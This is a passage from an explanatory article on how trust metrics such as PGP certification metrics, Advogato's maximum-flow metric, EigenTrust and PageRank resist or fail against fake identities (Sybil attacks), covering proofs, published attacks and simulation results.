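| Maximum flow, tuned against trickery | d = 3 | αd² = 8 | αd² = 8 |
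| Best possible | d = 3 | αd² = 8 | αd² = 8 |

The last two columns differ for Maurer's metric because an attacker can trick the same certifier three times.

All of this protection depends on d, which was low in practice. Levien and Aiken cite statistics showing that, among PGP keys connected to one another by chains of certificates in both directions, about 35 per cent had only one certifier. The 7,529 PGP keys that Reiter and Stubblebine used for their tests in 1995 had 13,896 certificates among them, fewer than two per key. Whatever metric they use, users of such a graph must either reject a large share of honest keys or accept forgeries that rest on one stolen key. To raise d, key owners would have to find more certifiers, and Levien and Aiken thought that only experience with a working system could show whether the extra effort was worthwhile.

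### One success allows unlimited forgeries

An attacker who steals three keys can use them for any number of forgeries. The flow metric makes a separate calculation for each target, so Dan's, Fay's and Ian's stolen keys can deliver a flow of 1 to every forgery. An attacker who used trickery can do the same, because the replacement keys can sign any number of certificates.

Twigg and Dimmock therefore measure a metric's resistance as the number of stolen keys divided by the number of forgeries those keys support. If three keys support 1,000 forgeries, the resistance is 0.003. They proved that resistance can never rise as the number of forgeries grows, but left open whether any metric could keep it constant.

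In his later thesis draft, Levien concluded that even the best metric that judges one target at a time is inadequate. An attacker can pick the accepted identity with the fewest certifiers and steal only that many keys to defeat the entire system. Levien blamed monotonicity, which most published metrics assumed. A metric is monotonic if adding vouches to the graph never makes it reject an identity it had accepted.

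If a metric is monotonic, an attacker whose stolen keys are enough for one forgery can use them for any number. Suppose the metric accepts a forgery X when the stolen keys certify only X. It must also accept a forgery Y when they certify only Y, since the two graphs have the same shape. If the keys certify both, the graph contains every vouch from each of the separate graphs, so the metric must accept both. The same argument extends to further forgeries. The attacker also no longer has to block the certificates for Jack's real key, because restoring them cannot make a monotonic metric reject the forgery.

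Designers had good reasons to want monotonicity. It suits a system in which newcomers present a few signed certificates to a checker, as Levien noted in a 2002 version of the thesis. The checker does not need the rest of the graph, because the missing certificates could only have helped the newcomer. For the same reason, an attacker who blocks certificates cannot gain entry for anyone the full graph would exclude.

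The metric that Levien used on Advogato limits the total number of fakes, but it lacks these advantages. It needs the whole graph, and new vouches for one identity can displace another identity. It still cannot prevent an attacker from replacing Jack's key, because the proof about graphs of the same shape applies to every metric.

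## How does Advogato limit the number of fake members, and where does its guarantee fail?

Levien used his whole-graph metric on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that he launched in November 1999. Because all identities on the site draw on one limited supply of trust, he could prove a limit on the number of fake members. The limit depends on which honest members the attacker has fooled, and Ruderman later showed that an attacker can raise it during the attack.

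Members of Advogato vouched for one another by issuing certificates at three levels, called Apprentice, Journeyer and Master. Members accepted by the trust metric could post articles and comments and edit information about software projects.

### How the metric chooses members

The site's February 2000 description, reprinted in *Advogato's Trust Metric concept* (2007), explains the procedure. The calculation starts from an artificial seed node that vouches for four accounts: raph, miguel, federico and alan. The software then finds each account's distance from the seed, which is the smallest number of vouches needed to reach it. This distance alone determines the account's capacity, the most trust that can enter it.

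| Distance from the seed | Capacity | Most it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed) | 800 | 799 |
| 1 | 200 | 199 |
| 2 | 200 | 199 |
| 3 | 50 | 49 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 0 |

An account keeps one unit of the trust that reaches it and can pass on the rest. Accounts near the seed have the highest capacities because they have to supply everyone further out. Levien chose this arrangement so that a few seed accounts could support a large membership.

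Advogato needs to limit the flow through each account, but standard methods for computing a maximum flow put limits on pipes, so the software splits every account x into two halves, x− and x+. All trust for x arrives at x−, which has two outgoing pipes. One has a width of 1 and leads to the supersink, a common destination for the whole network. The other leads to x+, and its width is the account's capacity minus 1. From x+, pipes of unlimited width lead to the first half of every account x has vouched for.

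The software then computes the maximum flow from the seed to the supersink. It accepts every account whose pipe to the supersink carries a unit. Each accepted account adds one unit to the total, so the maximum flow gives the largest membership the capacities allow.

The guarantee could still fail if an account passed on trust without keeping a unit, because a rejected account could then get others accepted. Advogato prevents this by building the flow one unit at a time, always along the shortest route that has room. A route that goes from an account x straight to the supersink is shorter than one that continues through x to another account, so x receives its own unit first. Later steps may reroute trust between accounts, but they never take that unit back, because every route ends at the supersink.

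The software runs the whole calculation once for each of the three levels. The Apprentice run uses all certificates, the Journeyer run uses Journeyer and Master certificates, and the Master run uses only Master certificates. Each account gets the highest level at which a run accepts it. A careless Apprentice certificate for a stranger therefore has no effect on the other two runs.

The settings also limit honest membership. All trust starts at the seed, which keeps one unit, so no run can accept more than 799 accounts. Anyone vouched for only by accounts seven or more steps from the seed cannot get in. A site that outgrows these limits has to raise some capacities or add seed accounts, but higher capacities let each fooled member admit more fakes.

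### The example graph under flow

In the example graph, D has mistakenly vouched for the attacker's node M, which vouches for 1,000 Sybils. Suppose capacity starts at 16 for S and halves with each step away from it, so A and B have 8 each, C and D have 4 each, M has 2 and every Sybil has 1.

The capacities are large enough for the honest members S, A, B, C and D to each receive their unit. D can pass on up to three more units. M can take only two of these, keeps one and passes the other to a Sybil. The other 999 Sybils get nothing because M has no units left.

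| Identity | Capacity | Trust received | Kept | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 16 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One Sybil | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The other 999 Sybils | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(C's unit could equally well come through B, which would change the figures for A and B but not the outcome.)

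The metric accepts seven identities, two of which belong to the attacker. Reachability accepted all 1,001 of the attacker's identities. If the attacker made a million Sybils, the metric would still accept only M and one Sybil.

Advogato's choice of which Sybil to accept is arbitrary, since they all occupy the same position in the graph. If M were an honest member who had recruited 1,000 real newcomers, Advogato would likewise accept one of them and reject the other 999. Ruderman considers PageRank fairer in this respect, because it gives the same score to any two nodes that have the same members vouching for them.

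The attacker could do slightly better by fooling D into also vouching for a second bad node, N. M and N would then each keep one unit and D's third unit would go to a Sybil, making three fakes in total. Further vouches from D would add none, because D would have no units left to pass on.

The attacker would gain more by fooling somebody closer to the seed. If B rather than D had vouched for M, M would be two steps from the seed and have a capacity of 4, enough to admit M and three Sybils. With more mistaken vouches from B, the attacker could get seven fakes accepted.

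### Why the limit holds

The limit on fakes in the example is a case of a general theorem. A confused node x with capacity c(x) can admit at most c(x) − 1 bad nodes, and the total number of bad nodes accepted is at most the sum of c(x) − 1 over all confused nodes.

The proof uses a cut. Put the seed and all the good and confused nodes on one side, and all the bad nodes and the supersink on the other. Trust can cross from the first side to the second in two ways:

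- An accepted good or confused node sends its own unit to the supersink.
- A confused node passes trust to a bad node that it has vouched for.

Good nodes have not vouched for any bad nodes, so trust cannot flow directly from good nodes to bad ones. Some trust may flow back from bad nodes to honest ones if the bad nodes have vouched for them.

The total flow equals the number of accepted nodes. It also equals the trust that crosses the cut minus any that flows back. Therefore:

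accepted honest nodes + accepted bad nodes = accepted honest nodes + trust passed from confused to bad nodes − trust that flows back

Subtracting the number of accepted honest nodes from both sides shows that the number of accepted bad nodes cannot exceed the trust passed from confused nodes to bad ones. All the trust that a confused node x passes on must go through the pipe from x− to x+, whose width is c(x) − 1. Adding up these widths over all confused nodes gives the theorem.

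In the example, D is the only confused node and has a capacity of 4, so the limit is 3 fakes. With Advogato's capacities from 2000, one confused member at distance 3 could admit at most 49 fakes, and ten at distance 4 could admit at most 110 in total. None of these limits depends on the number of Sybils.

The theorem limits how many fakes get in but doesn't cover how hard it is to fool a member. Advogato assumes that members with high capacity are correspondingly hard to fool. Ruderman saw little reason to believe that a member one step closer to the seed is four times harder to trick. A busy developer near the seed might be more careful than most, or might get more requests and check each one less carefully.

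### An attacker can raise the capacities

Ruderman's second objection is that an attacker can change members' distances from the seed, and their capacities depend on those distances. This objection holds even if the effort needed to fool a member does equal that member's capacity.

In Ruderman's example, some members have a capacity of 400, and capacity falls to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 at successive distances. The attacker fools one member, y, who has a capacity of 400, and 400 fringe members, who each have a capacity of 1. The cost is 400 + 400 × 1 = 800. Before the attack, y could pass on 399 units and the fringe members could pass on none, so the theorem would seem to limit the attacker to 399 fakes.

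The attacker then gets y to vouch for a bad node, which in turn vouches for all 400 fringe members. The bad node is one step beyond y, and the fringe members are now two steps beyond y. Their capacity rises from 1 to 25, so each can now pass on 24 units. The limit becomes:

400 × 24 + 1 × 399 = 9,999

The attacker's total cost is still only 800, because the fringe members had low costs when the attacker fooled them. If the attacker doubles both the capacity of y and the number of fringe members, and capacities fall with distance in the same way, the cost doubles but the limit on fake members roughly quadruples.

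The new limit is 9,999, but the number of fakes that actually get in could be much lower, because higher capacity helps only if there is trust to fill it. At most 399 units can come through y, so the rest must reach the fringe members from the honest people who vouched for them. Before the attack, those people had a capacity of at most 2 and could pass on at most one unit each. If they stayed where they were, each fringe member would need about 25 of them, all with a unit to spare, for the attacker to reach 9,999. If each fringe member had only one, the fringe members would add nothing, and the attacker would get no more than the original 399.

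However, the vouchers' capacities could also rise, because the attack brings a voucher closer to the seed when the fringe member has vouched for it in return. How much an attacker would gain on a real network therefore depends on how densely its members vouch for one another. Ruderman did not test the attack on Advogato's data, but his example shows that the proof no longer guarantees that a small effort yields only a few fakes.

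Ruderman's post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* describes an attacker who makes a hard-to-confuse member vouch directly for easily confused ones. In a reply defending the proof, Matt Brubeck pointed out that an attacker can make a bad node look trustworthy by controlling its behavior, but has no such control over how people see somebody else's account. He argued that the proof holds if confused members can be led to vouch only for the attacker's own nodes.

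Ruderman answered that the attack still works under that restriction if the vouch goes through one of the attacker's nodes. In the example above, this detour lowers the fringe members' new capacity from 100 to 25, and therefore the limit from 39,999 to 9,999. Ruderman said the detour weakens the attack by at most a factor of four, and Brubeck accepted the point.

The guarantee therefore depends on whether the attacker can change the capacities of honest members. The theorem is correct for the capacities that members have once the attack is in place. It would limit fakes in proportion to the attacker's spending only if those capacities matched what the attacker had paid. That requires that vouches from bad nodes never bring an honest member closer to the seed. Levien noted that an attacker may control vouches from bad nodes to good ones. Such vouches are harmless in the flow calculation, since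 they can only return trust to honest members, but the software also uses them to measure distance from the seed.

Advogato cannot use the capacities from before the attack, because the software cannot distinguish the attack's vouches from the others. Ruderman showed that PageRank avoids this problem because its limit depends on the confused nodes' scores before the attack.

### What happened on the site

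Levien reported that after about 18 months Advogato had over 1,000 active accounts and extremely little spam, trolling or other abuse. He called this "strong anecdotal evidence" that the metric worked. But his draft thesis gives no figures for abuse, and its results section is mostly a list of data to add. It also doesn't compare Advogato with a similar site that lacked the metric, or show that anybody had seriously attacked it. A small site for programmers might have had little spam in 2001 even without the metric.

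*FOAF and OpenID* (2007), by a developer on another project, also says the metric seems to work well in practice against spammers, and proposes letting anyone Advogato had certified as a Journeyer or above comment on the project's blog. In a 2009 chapter, Levien concluded that Advogato's metrics had met their goals, but added that the assumptions behind the calculation have to match how the site really works.

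The theory behind Advogato's guarantee treats a vouch for a fake account as a rare mistake, but one fake account on the site collected hundreds. Somebody registered the name "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Ruderman found that by December 2004, 288 users had certified the account as a Master. Only three accounts had more Master certificates, and the metric accepted "rms" as a Master.

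At least one of the 288 wrote that he was reasonably sure the account wasn't Stallman's, but that Stallman deserved the recognition anyway. He meant his certificate as admiration for Stallman, but in the metric it counted as trust in whoever held the account's password. With the capacities from 2000, the owner of "rms" could have used it to bring in up to 199 other fakes, depending on its distance from the seed. An account with so many vouchers was probably close to the seed, and Ruderman's attack also requires an account there.

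Because the certificates were public, members felt social pressure when issuing them. Ruderman thought some of this pressure was useful, since nobody wanted a reputation for certifying frauds. But members could also feel obliged to certify friends as Masters when Apprentice would have been more accurate. Advogato also used the certificates to choose which members' online diaries to show each reader, using a separate metric with the reader as the seed. Salon (2000) called the diaries by far the best part of the site, so many members had a reason to certify people for writing well.

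Members also disagreed about what the levels meant. In a 2003 diary entry, *I love the smell of*, a member says he felt silly giving an Apprentice certificate to a programmer he considered a genius, but did so because most of the man's work was not free software. He also raised his certificate for himself to Master, which had no effect on the calculation because trust that an account sends to itself gets no closer to the supersink.

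Some honest members would vouch for people almost on request. *Is Advogato Relevant?*, a blog post by a fan of the programming language Ruby, invites readers to join the site and offers to get them certified if they leave a comment. An attacker could have accepted that offer as easily as a programmer could.

Members also did not judge one another independently. Stewart (2011), in *Advogato Online Open Source Community, 2000-2001*, analysed how members' ratings changed over time and found that people tended to judge others by the number and status of the members who had already rated them. This would help a fake account that already had a few vouches from prominent members, and may partly explain why "rms" did so well. It also makes fooling 400 members easier than the theory assumes, because the first mistakes make later ones more likely.

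*Bowling Alone and Trust Decline in Social Network Sites* (Massa, Salvetti and Tomasoni, 2009) reports that the community grew from about 300 users to almost 6,500 over four years, and that trust between members declined as it grew.

Some of the worst quarrels were over real people whom the metric had accepted. Luke Leighton, a developer at the centre of one, gave his side in *web-of-trust for code reviews to manage trusting dependencies* (Leighton, 2019). He had more than 150 Master certificates, and critics publicly demanded that Levien remove his articles or his certification. Levien refused because stepping in would have destroyed his impartiality, and he told the critics to persuade the 150 certifiers instead.

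Leighton concluded that the metric had worked and that the community failed because people rejected the ideas of members the metric had accepted. He was hardly neutral, but his distinction is sound. The theorem limits how many of an attacker's accounts get in, but it does not protect against a real member whom 150 colleagues admire and others cannot stand. He also complained that the original software had no way for certificates to expire or for members to renew or revoke them. A careless vouch from 2000 could therefore still carry trust years later.

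Steve Rainwater took over Advogato from Levien in 2007, and the site closed in 2016. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a proposed internet specification, also computes trust as a flow out of seed nodes. Its edges represent the volume of past dealings between two parties, whereas Advogato's represented one member vouching for another.

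## What do EigenTrust and PageRank guarantee against fake identities?

Advogato accepts or rejects each account, while EigenTrust and PageRank use random walks on the trust graph to divide a fixed total of trust among all identities. Ruderman proved a limit on the attacker's share that does not depend on the number of Sybils, as long as no walk starts at one of the attacker's nodes. But the limit is useful only when few well-placed honest users have vouched for the attacker, and the most effective attack in the EigenTrust simulations gains these vouches by providing good service.

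### How EigenTrust turns ratings into scores

On early-2000s file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, anybody could answer a search with a fake or damaged file. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring the members, or peers, rather than the files, because a malicious peer can produce any number of bad files. In this system, a peer vouches for another by recording good downloads from it.

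After each download, peer i rates the supplier j +1 if the file was good and −1 if it was not. The sum of these ratings, s_ij, is i's local trust in j. Suppose Rosa has had 10 good and 2 bad downloads from Tom, 3 good and 1 bad from Uma, and 1 good and 4 bad from Vic. Her local trust is 8 in Tom, 2 in Uma and −3 in Vic.

EigenTrust then turns negative values into zero and divides each value by the peer's total:

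c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

This step, called normalisation, gives Tom 0.8, Uma 0.2 and Vic 0.

Rosa can now form an opinion of Wendy, whom she has never dealt with, by asking Tom and Uma and weighting their answers by her trust in them. If Tom's normalised trust in Wendy is 0.5 and Uma's is 0.25, Rosa's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. In general, i's trust in k after asking friends is Σ_j c_ij c_jk.

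Let C be the matrix whose row i holds peer i's normalised ratings. Multiplying a list of trust scores by C^T, which is C with its rows and columns swapped, passes each peer's trust on in proportion to their ratings. If Rosa starts with her own ratings, multiplying once takes her friends' ratings into account, and multiplying twice takes in those of her friends' friends. Under certain conditions on the graph, repeated multiplication converges to the same list of scores, t, whichever peer's ratings it starts from. Multiplying t by C^T leaves it unchanged, so t is an eigenvector of C^T, which is where EigenTrust gets its name.

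### What normalisation prevents

EigenTrust normalises each peer's ratings, so a peer can only divide its own trust among others. However many good downloads a malicious peer claims from a partner, it can't give that partner more than its own trust. Without normalisation, it could claim a million and outweigh every honest rating.

Normalisation also discards information. Vic gets the same zero as a stranger even though Rosa had a bad experience with him, a limitation Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. The values are also relative, so equal scores from Rosa for two peers don't show whether both are excellent or both are mediocre.

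Subtracting bad downloads from good ones also hides how reliable a peer is, as Fan, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *EigenTrust++* (2012). A peer with 10,000 good and 9,980 bad downloads gets the same local trust, 20, as a peer with 20 good downloads and no bad ones.

Normalisation also does not stop a group from passing trust around among its members. If the attacker's node M and its Sybils in the example graph vouch only for one another, a random walk that reaches M can never leave the group. Walks that reach a dead end elsewhere restart from S, and one in four of those reaches M, so the attacker would eventually hold all the trust.

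### Restarting at pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust deals with this by regularly returning some trust to a few pre-trusted peers, who serve as the seed. The full update is:

t(k+1) = (1 − a) C^T t(k) + a p

Here t(k) is the list of scores after k rounds, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The list p gives each pre-trusted peer an equal share and every other peer zero. A peer that has given no positive ratings counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers.

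The same calculation describes a random walk. At each step, the walk jumps to a randomly chosen pre-trusted peer with probability a. Otherwise it follows the current peer's ratings, so from Rosa it goes to Tom four times as often as to Uma. A peer's score is the fraction of time the walk spends there in the long run. The attacker can still trap the walk, but only until the next jump.

In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, EigenTrust's scores converged in fewer than ten rounds. EigenTrust depends on the pre-trusted peers being honest, and Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers.

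EigenTrust has no central server, so peers compute one another's scores. Several peers, chosen by a hash of the scored peer's address, calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues note that a group making up over 40 per cent of the network could corrupt these votes. They thought such a large group unlikely without a Sybil attack, so Sybils threaten the calculation as well as the ratings used in it.

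### The 2003 simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated file-sharing networks. Each network had three pre-trusted peers, which are included among the good peers in the table below. Good peers mistakenly sent a bad file 5 per cent of the time. Malicious peers attached themselves to the best-connected members and answered a large share of the searches.

A peer choosing among suppliers picked one with probability proportional to its score. If peers had always picked the supplier with the highest score, one popular peer could have ended up serving almost everybody. Because newcomers started with a score of zero, peers also had a 10 per cent chance of picking a supplier with that score.

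| Threat model | What the malicious peers do | Network | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: individuals | Send only bad files, and rate highly any malicious peers they happen to meet | 63 good peers, with malicious peers making up 0 to 70% of the network | About 10% of downloads are bad |
| B: collective | Send only bad files, and pass all their trust around a ring | As for A | About 10% bad with 40% malicious peers, against 87% without EigenTrust |
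| C: camouflage | Form the same ring, but send some good files | 53 good and 20 malicious peers (27%) | At worst 28% bad, when half of their files are good |
| D: spies | Some send only good files and give all their trust to partners who send only bad ones | 63 good and 40 malicious peers (39%) | About 5,000 bad downloads for every 500 good files supplied |
| E: Sybil attack | Send one bad file, then return under a new identity | Not simulated | None |
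| F: virus spreaders | Send one infected file in every 100 requests | Not simulated | None |

Kamvar and colleagues concluded that the spies had the best strategy. Camouflage produced only about 2,500 bad downloads for the same 500 good files. EigenTrust passes trust along because Kamvar and colleagues assumed that peers who supply good files are also likely to rate others honestly. The spies violate this assumption while giving the peers who download from them no reason to complain.

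In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2007), Donato, Paniccia and colleagues simulated a network with 100 good and 5 pre-trusted peers and found that the spies did even more damage. The table gives the percentage of bad downloads with EigenTrust in place.

| Malicious share of peers | A: individuals | C: camouflage | D: spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 23% |
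| 25% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 14% | 25% | 60% |

Donato and colleagues proposed penalising any peer that gives good ratings to suppliers whom trusted peers have rated badly. This exposes the spies, and it cut bad downloads in model D to 2 or 3 per cent. The method can also penalise honest peers, although careful tuning kept such errors below 3 per cent. The method worked less well against malicious peers who rated others truthfully. In one such test, where 70 per cent of peers were malicious, 12 per cent of downloads were still bad.

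The Sybil attack in model E works without spies because a tenth of all downloads go to peers with a score of zero. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of new identities and discard each one after it sends a single bad file. Honest newcomers then hardly ever get chosen, so they cannot build a reputation. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each newcomer solve a CAPTCHA, but this lost most of its effect once attackers could buy solved CAPTCHAs cheaply.

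### Ruderman's bound for PageRank

Simulations can only show how a metric handles the attacks somebody thought of. For PageRank there is also a proof. In Ruderman's description, a walk starts at a node drawn from a chosen seed distribution. At each node it stops with probability p, and otherwise follows one of the node's vouches at random. A node's rank is the probability that the walk ends there. (This p is a single number that plays the part of EigenTrust's a, and has nothing to do with the list of pre-trusted peers.)

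**If no walk starts at an attacker's node, the total rank of all the attacker's nodes is at most (1/p − 1) times the total rank that the confused nodes had before the attack.**

The proof has three steps. Let h be the probability that a walk ever reaches a confused node.

1. A walk can enter the attacker's part of the graph only from a confused node. To do so it has to continue at least once after reaching a confused node, which happens with probability 1 − p. The attacker's total rank is therefore at most (1 − p)h.
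2. The attack does not change h. Until a walk reaches its first confused node it has visited only good nodes, and their vouches are the same before and after.
3. Before the attack, a walk that reached a confused node stopped there with probability at least p. The confused nodes' earlier total rank, R, was therefore at least ph, which means that h is at most R/p.

Together these steps give a limit of (1 − p)R/p, or (1/p − 1)R, a formula that does not include the number of Sybils. With p = 0.15, the value in the original PageRank paper, the limit is about 5.67R.

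### The example graph under PageRank

Suppose every walk starts at S and p is 0.15. If walks never stopped early, one in four would reach M. Because a walk must continue at S, B and D to get there, the actual probability is 0.85³/4, or about 0.154. Walks that reach M end at M or at one of its Sybils, so 0.154 is also the attacker's total rank.

| Identity | Rank before the attack | Rank after the attack |
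|---|---|---|
| S | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| A | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| B | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| D | 0.181 | 0.027 |
| M | – | 0.023 |
| All 1,000 Sybils together | – | 0.131 |

With a million Sybils, the last figure would still be 0.131, divided among more identities. All of the attacker's rank is taken from D, because walks that used to end at D now continue to M.

Ruderman's formula is much less precise here. It gives an upper limit of 5.67 × 0.181, or 1.02, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit is this high because step 3 allows for as few as 15 per cent of the walks that reached D having ended there, when in fact all of them did, since D had vouched for nobody. If D had already vouched for another honest member, its earlier rank would have been 0.027 and the formula would have given 0.154.

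PageRank ranks members but, unlike Advogato, does not decide whom to admit. A site could set a threshold, such as a rank of at least 0.01. An attacker whose identities have a total rank of 0.154 could then get at most 15 of them admitted. But thresholds also exclude honest members with low ranks, and ranks tend to fall as a network grows because they always add up to 1.

### Where walks start and how soon they stop

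The bound fails if walks can start at the attacker's nodes. The attacker owns 1,001 of the 1,006 nodes in the example, so if every node is equally likely to be the start, a walk has a 1,001 in 1,006 chance of starting at one of the attacker's nodes, and it then never leaves. Walks that arrive through D bring the attacker's total rank to about 99.6 per cent. The original PageRank paper included this uniform start as an option, and Ruderman and Levien point out that an attacker can defeat it just by creating pages.

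One alternative is to start every walk at a trusted page, such as the volunteer-edited web directory dmoz.org. Ruderman says this works surprisingly well but does not seem very fair. Another alternative is to divide the starts equally among the main pages of all registered domains. Sybils then cost money, because each domain costs about $10. If there were a million domains, an attacker who registered 10,000 more for $100,000 would get about 1 per cent of the starts.

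With a stopping probability of p = 0.5, the attacker's total in the example falls from 0.154 to 0.031, but the seed keeps half of all the rank and C drops from 0.542 to 0.188. With p = 0.15, a walk that meets no dead ends takes 5.67 steps on average, which Levien thought was probably a good balance between reaching honest pages and keeping attackers out.

Ruderman also argued that PageRank sets a more sensible level of difficulty for an attack than Advogato does. He expected the effort or money needed to fool a website to be roughly proportional to its rank, since popular sites guard themselves better and charge more for links. This seems plausible for websites, but he offered no measurements.

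### Does the bound protect EigenTrust?

EigenTrust's equation has the same form as PageRank's, so Ruderman's proof also applies to EigenTrust, with a in place of p. The ratings only change how likely the walk is to follow each vouch. The proof requires all pre-trusted peers to be honest, and a confused node is any honest peer with positive local trust in a malicious one.

This definition explains why the spies do so well. An honest peer becomes confused by downloading good files from a spy and rating them accurately. If most honest peers have done so, nearly every walk reaches a confused node. The theorem still holds, but it offers little protection, because its bound allows the attacker up to 85 per cent of the trust when a is 0.15. In models A and B the malicious peers send only bad files, so they get few good ratings and EigenTrust does well.

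### Criticisms of EigenTrust

Traupman claims in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (2007) that EigenTrust does not resist Sybils. In his simulated online market, attackers exchanged good ratings with their own Sybils so that a random walk reaching the attacker would keep coming back. One Sybil measurably raised the attacker's score, and 50 Sybils more than doubled it.

In the example graph, suppose M has no Sybils and vouches for nobody. Every walk that reaches M returns to S at the next step, and with a = 0.15 M's EigenTrust score is about 0.056. If M creates one Sybil and the two vouch for each other, a walk that reaches M goes back and forth between them until it restarts. M's own score rises to 0.154 (it matches the earlier figure only by coincidence), and the pair's combined score is 0.285. Adding another 999 Sybils would not increase either score.

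Ruderman's bound for this case is 0.398, so the attack does not refute it. EigenTrust is attack-resistant here but not Sybilproof, because M gains by creating a Sybil. In the 2003 simulations, forming a collective hardly raised malicious peers' scores, but Traupman's result shows that this does not hold for every attacker. The simulated peers sent only bad files and had little trust from honest peers to multiply, whereas Traupman's attackers already had reputations.

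Traupman also argued that EigenTrust cannot be Sybilproof because every user shares the same pre-trusted peers, which he said made the scores symmetric. This argument is doubtful, since swapping a pre-trusted peer with an ordinary one would change the scores. His warning about the power of pre-trusted peers is stronger, because when they turned dishonest, the disposable Sybils they created had scores nine times higher on average than those of other attackers.

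Traupman's first remedy, Relative Rank, compares each user's EigenTrust score with the best scores among users who have received the same number of ratings. Ratings from Sybils raise both a user's score and the number of ratings received, so they did not help attackers outside the pre-trusted group. In a simulated market where 95 per cent of users were mostly honest, Relative Rank raised the share of successful transactions from 86.6 to 95.6 per cent. Traupman admitted that he could not prove that it resists Sybils, and that the resistance he observed might be an artefact of his simulation settings.

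Traupman's second remedy, RAW, forbids the walk to visit any node twice between restarts, so Sybils cannot send it back to the attacker. (Hitting-time reputation uses a similar idea, counting whether a walk reaches a node rather than how often.) An attacker can still use dead-end Sybils to make the walk restart sooner and spend less time at other people's nodes. Traupman proved that this can multiply the attacker's expected score by at most about 2.6 when the walk continues with probability 0.85 at each step.

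*Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack* (Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues, 2012) argues that EigenTrust ranks peers near the pre-trusted ones above those further away. This makes it vulnerable when a network divides into communities. It also allows a targeted attack based on eigenvector centrality, a measure that ranks a node highly when other highly ranked nodes link to it.

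In the example graph, fooling C instead of D would triple the attacker's total PageRank, to 0.461. Distance from the seed also lowers honest members' scores. Even along a chain with no branches, only about 20 per cent of walks get ten steps from the seed when p is 0.15.

This criticism, based on simulations, concerns EigenTrust's general claim to effectiveness. It doesn't contradict Ruderman's theorem, which already allows a larger gain from fooling a highly ranked node. Chiluka and colleagues propose letting each user choose trusted peers from their social network, and report better results than EigenTrust's under several kinds of attack.

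Fan and colleagues questioned the 2003 simulations' assumption that peers who supply good files also rate others honestly. They repeated models A and B with good peers giving some dishonest ratings, and bad downloads rose quickly as the percentage of dishonest ratings increased. When 40 per cent of good peers' ratings were dishonest and 10 to 30 per cent of all peers were malicious, EigenTrust did worse than picking suppliers at random.

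This shows that the good results for models A and B depended on honest ratings. It does not refute the theorem, because a peer that gives an attacker an undeserved good rating counts as confused, whatever its motive.

EigenTrust++, a replacement for EigenTrust, makes three changes. It measures local trust by the proportion of good downloads, gives more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble the user's own, and passes trust only along connections that are strong enough. It did about as well as EigenTrust in models A and B and clearly better in C and D.

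However, the new measure of local trust gives a peer a perfect score after a single good download, the same score as after a thousand, which helps an attacker with many new identities. It also gives 0.4 to a peer whose files are bad 60 per cent of the time, where EigenTrust would give zero. Attackers might also copy honest users' ratings to look similar to them, but none of the four simulated attacks includes this tactic. Fan and colleagues offer no theorem comparable to Ruderman's, so the evidence for EigenTrust++ is limited to the attacks they simulated.

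### The bottleneck property

Levien suggested that maximum flow and random walks resist Sybils for the same reason, which he called the bottleneck property. Suppose s vouches for t. A metric has the property if the total trust passing from s to t does not change significantly when t's own vouches change. If s is honest and t belongs to the attacker, the attacker cannot get much more trust from s by connecting fake identities to t.

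In the example, that vouch is D's for M. Under PageRank, a walk crosses from D to M with probability 0.154, whether M has no Sybils or a million. Under Advogato's method, with the capacities used earlier, one unit of trust crosses if M has no Sybils, and two units cross if it has any. Because the Sybils share a limited amount under both methods, adding more of them lowers the rank PageRank gives each one and the fraction Advogato admits.

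A metric that judges each identity separately lacks this property. Levien conjectured that all attack-resistant metrics have the bottleneck property, but he had no proof. He stated it only informally, and proving it would first require an exact definition of "significantly".

Even if the conjecture is true, a metric with this property may not be attack-resistant. The property concerns the trust that enters t, but in Ruderman's attack on Advogato, a bad node's vouches raise the capacities of honest members elsewhere in the graph. More trust can then reach the attacker through those members, even if the amount entering the first bad node stays the same.

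## Can any reputation score be completely proof against fake identities?

Under EigenTrust, the attacker's node M nearly tripled its score by creating one Sybil, although a thousand more would not have raised it further. Under a Sybilproof score, M would have gained nothing from even the first. Whether such a score exists depends partly on whether the calculation starts from a chosen viewpoint, called a seed, and partly on whether the attacker wants a higher score, a higher rank or more work from other people. Some scores with a seed prevent an attacker from using Sybils to raise its score or rank. Preventing it from getting more work is harder, because each Sybil can use its own score to obtain work.

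### Copying the whole graph

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric score is Sybilproof, except the trivial one that ranks everybody equally. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of vouches, so renaming the identities doesn't change their scores. Counting vouches is symmetric, and so is PageRank if its random walk is equally likely to start at any identity.

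Suppose Amy and Ben vouch for Cass, and Cass vouches for Ben. A count of vouches gives Cass two, Ben one and Amy none. To catch up with Cass, Amy creates three Sybils and copies all the vouches:

```
Original:     Amy  → Cass  ⇄ Ben
Amy's copy:   Amy′ → Cass′ ⇄ Ben′
```

Swapping every name with its copy leaves the pattern of vouches unchanged, so any symmetric scoring method must give Cass′ the same score as Cass. Amy controls Cass′, so she now has an identity that scores as high as Cass, who used to rank above her.

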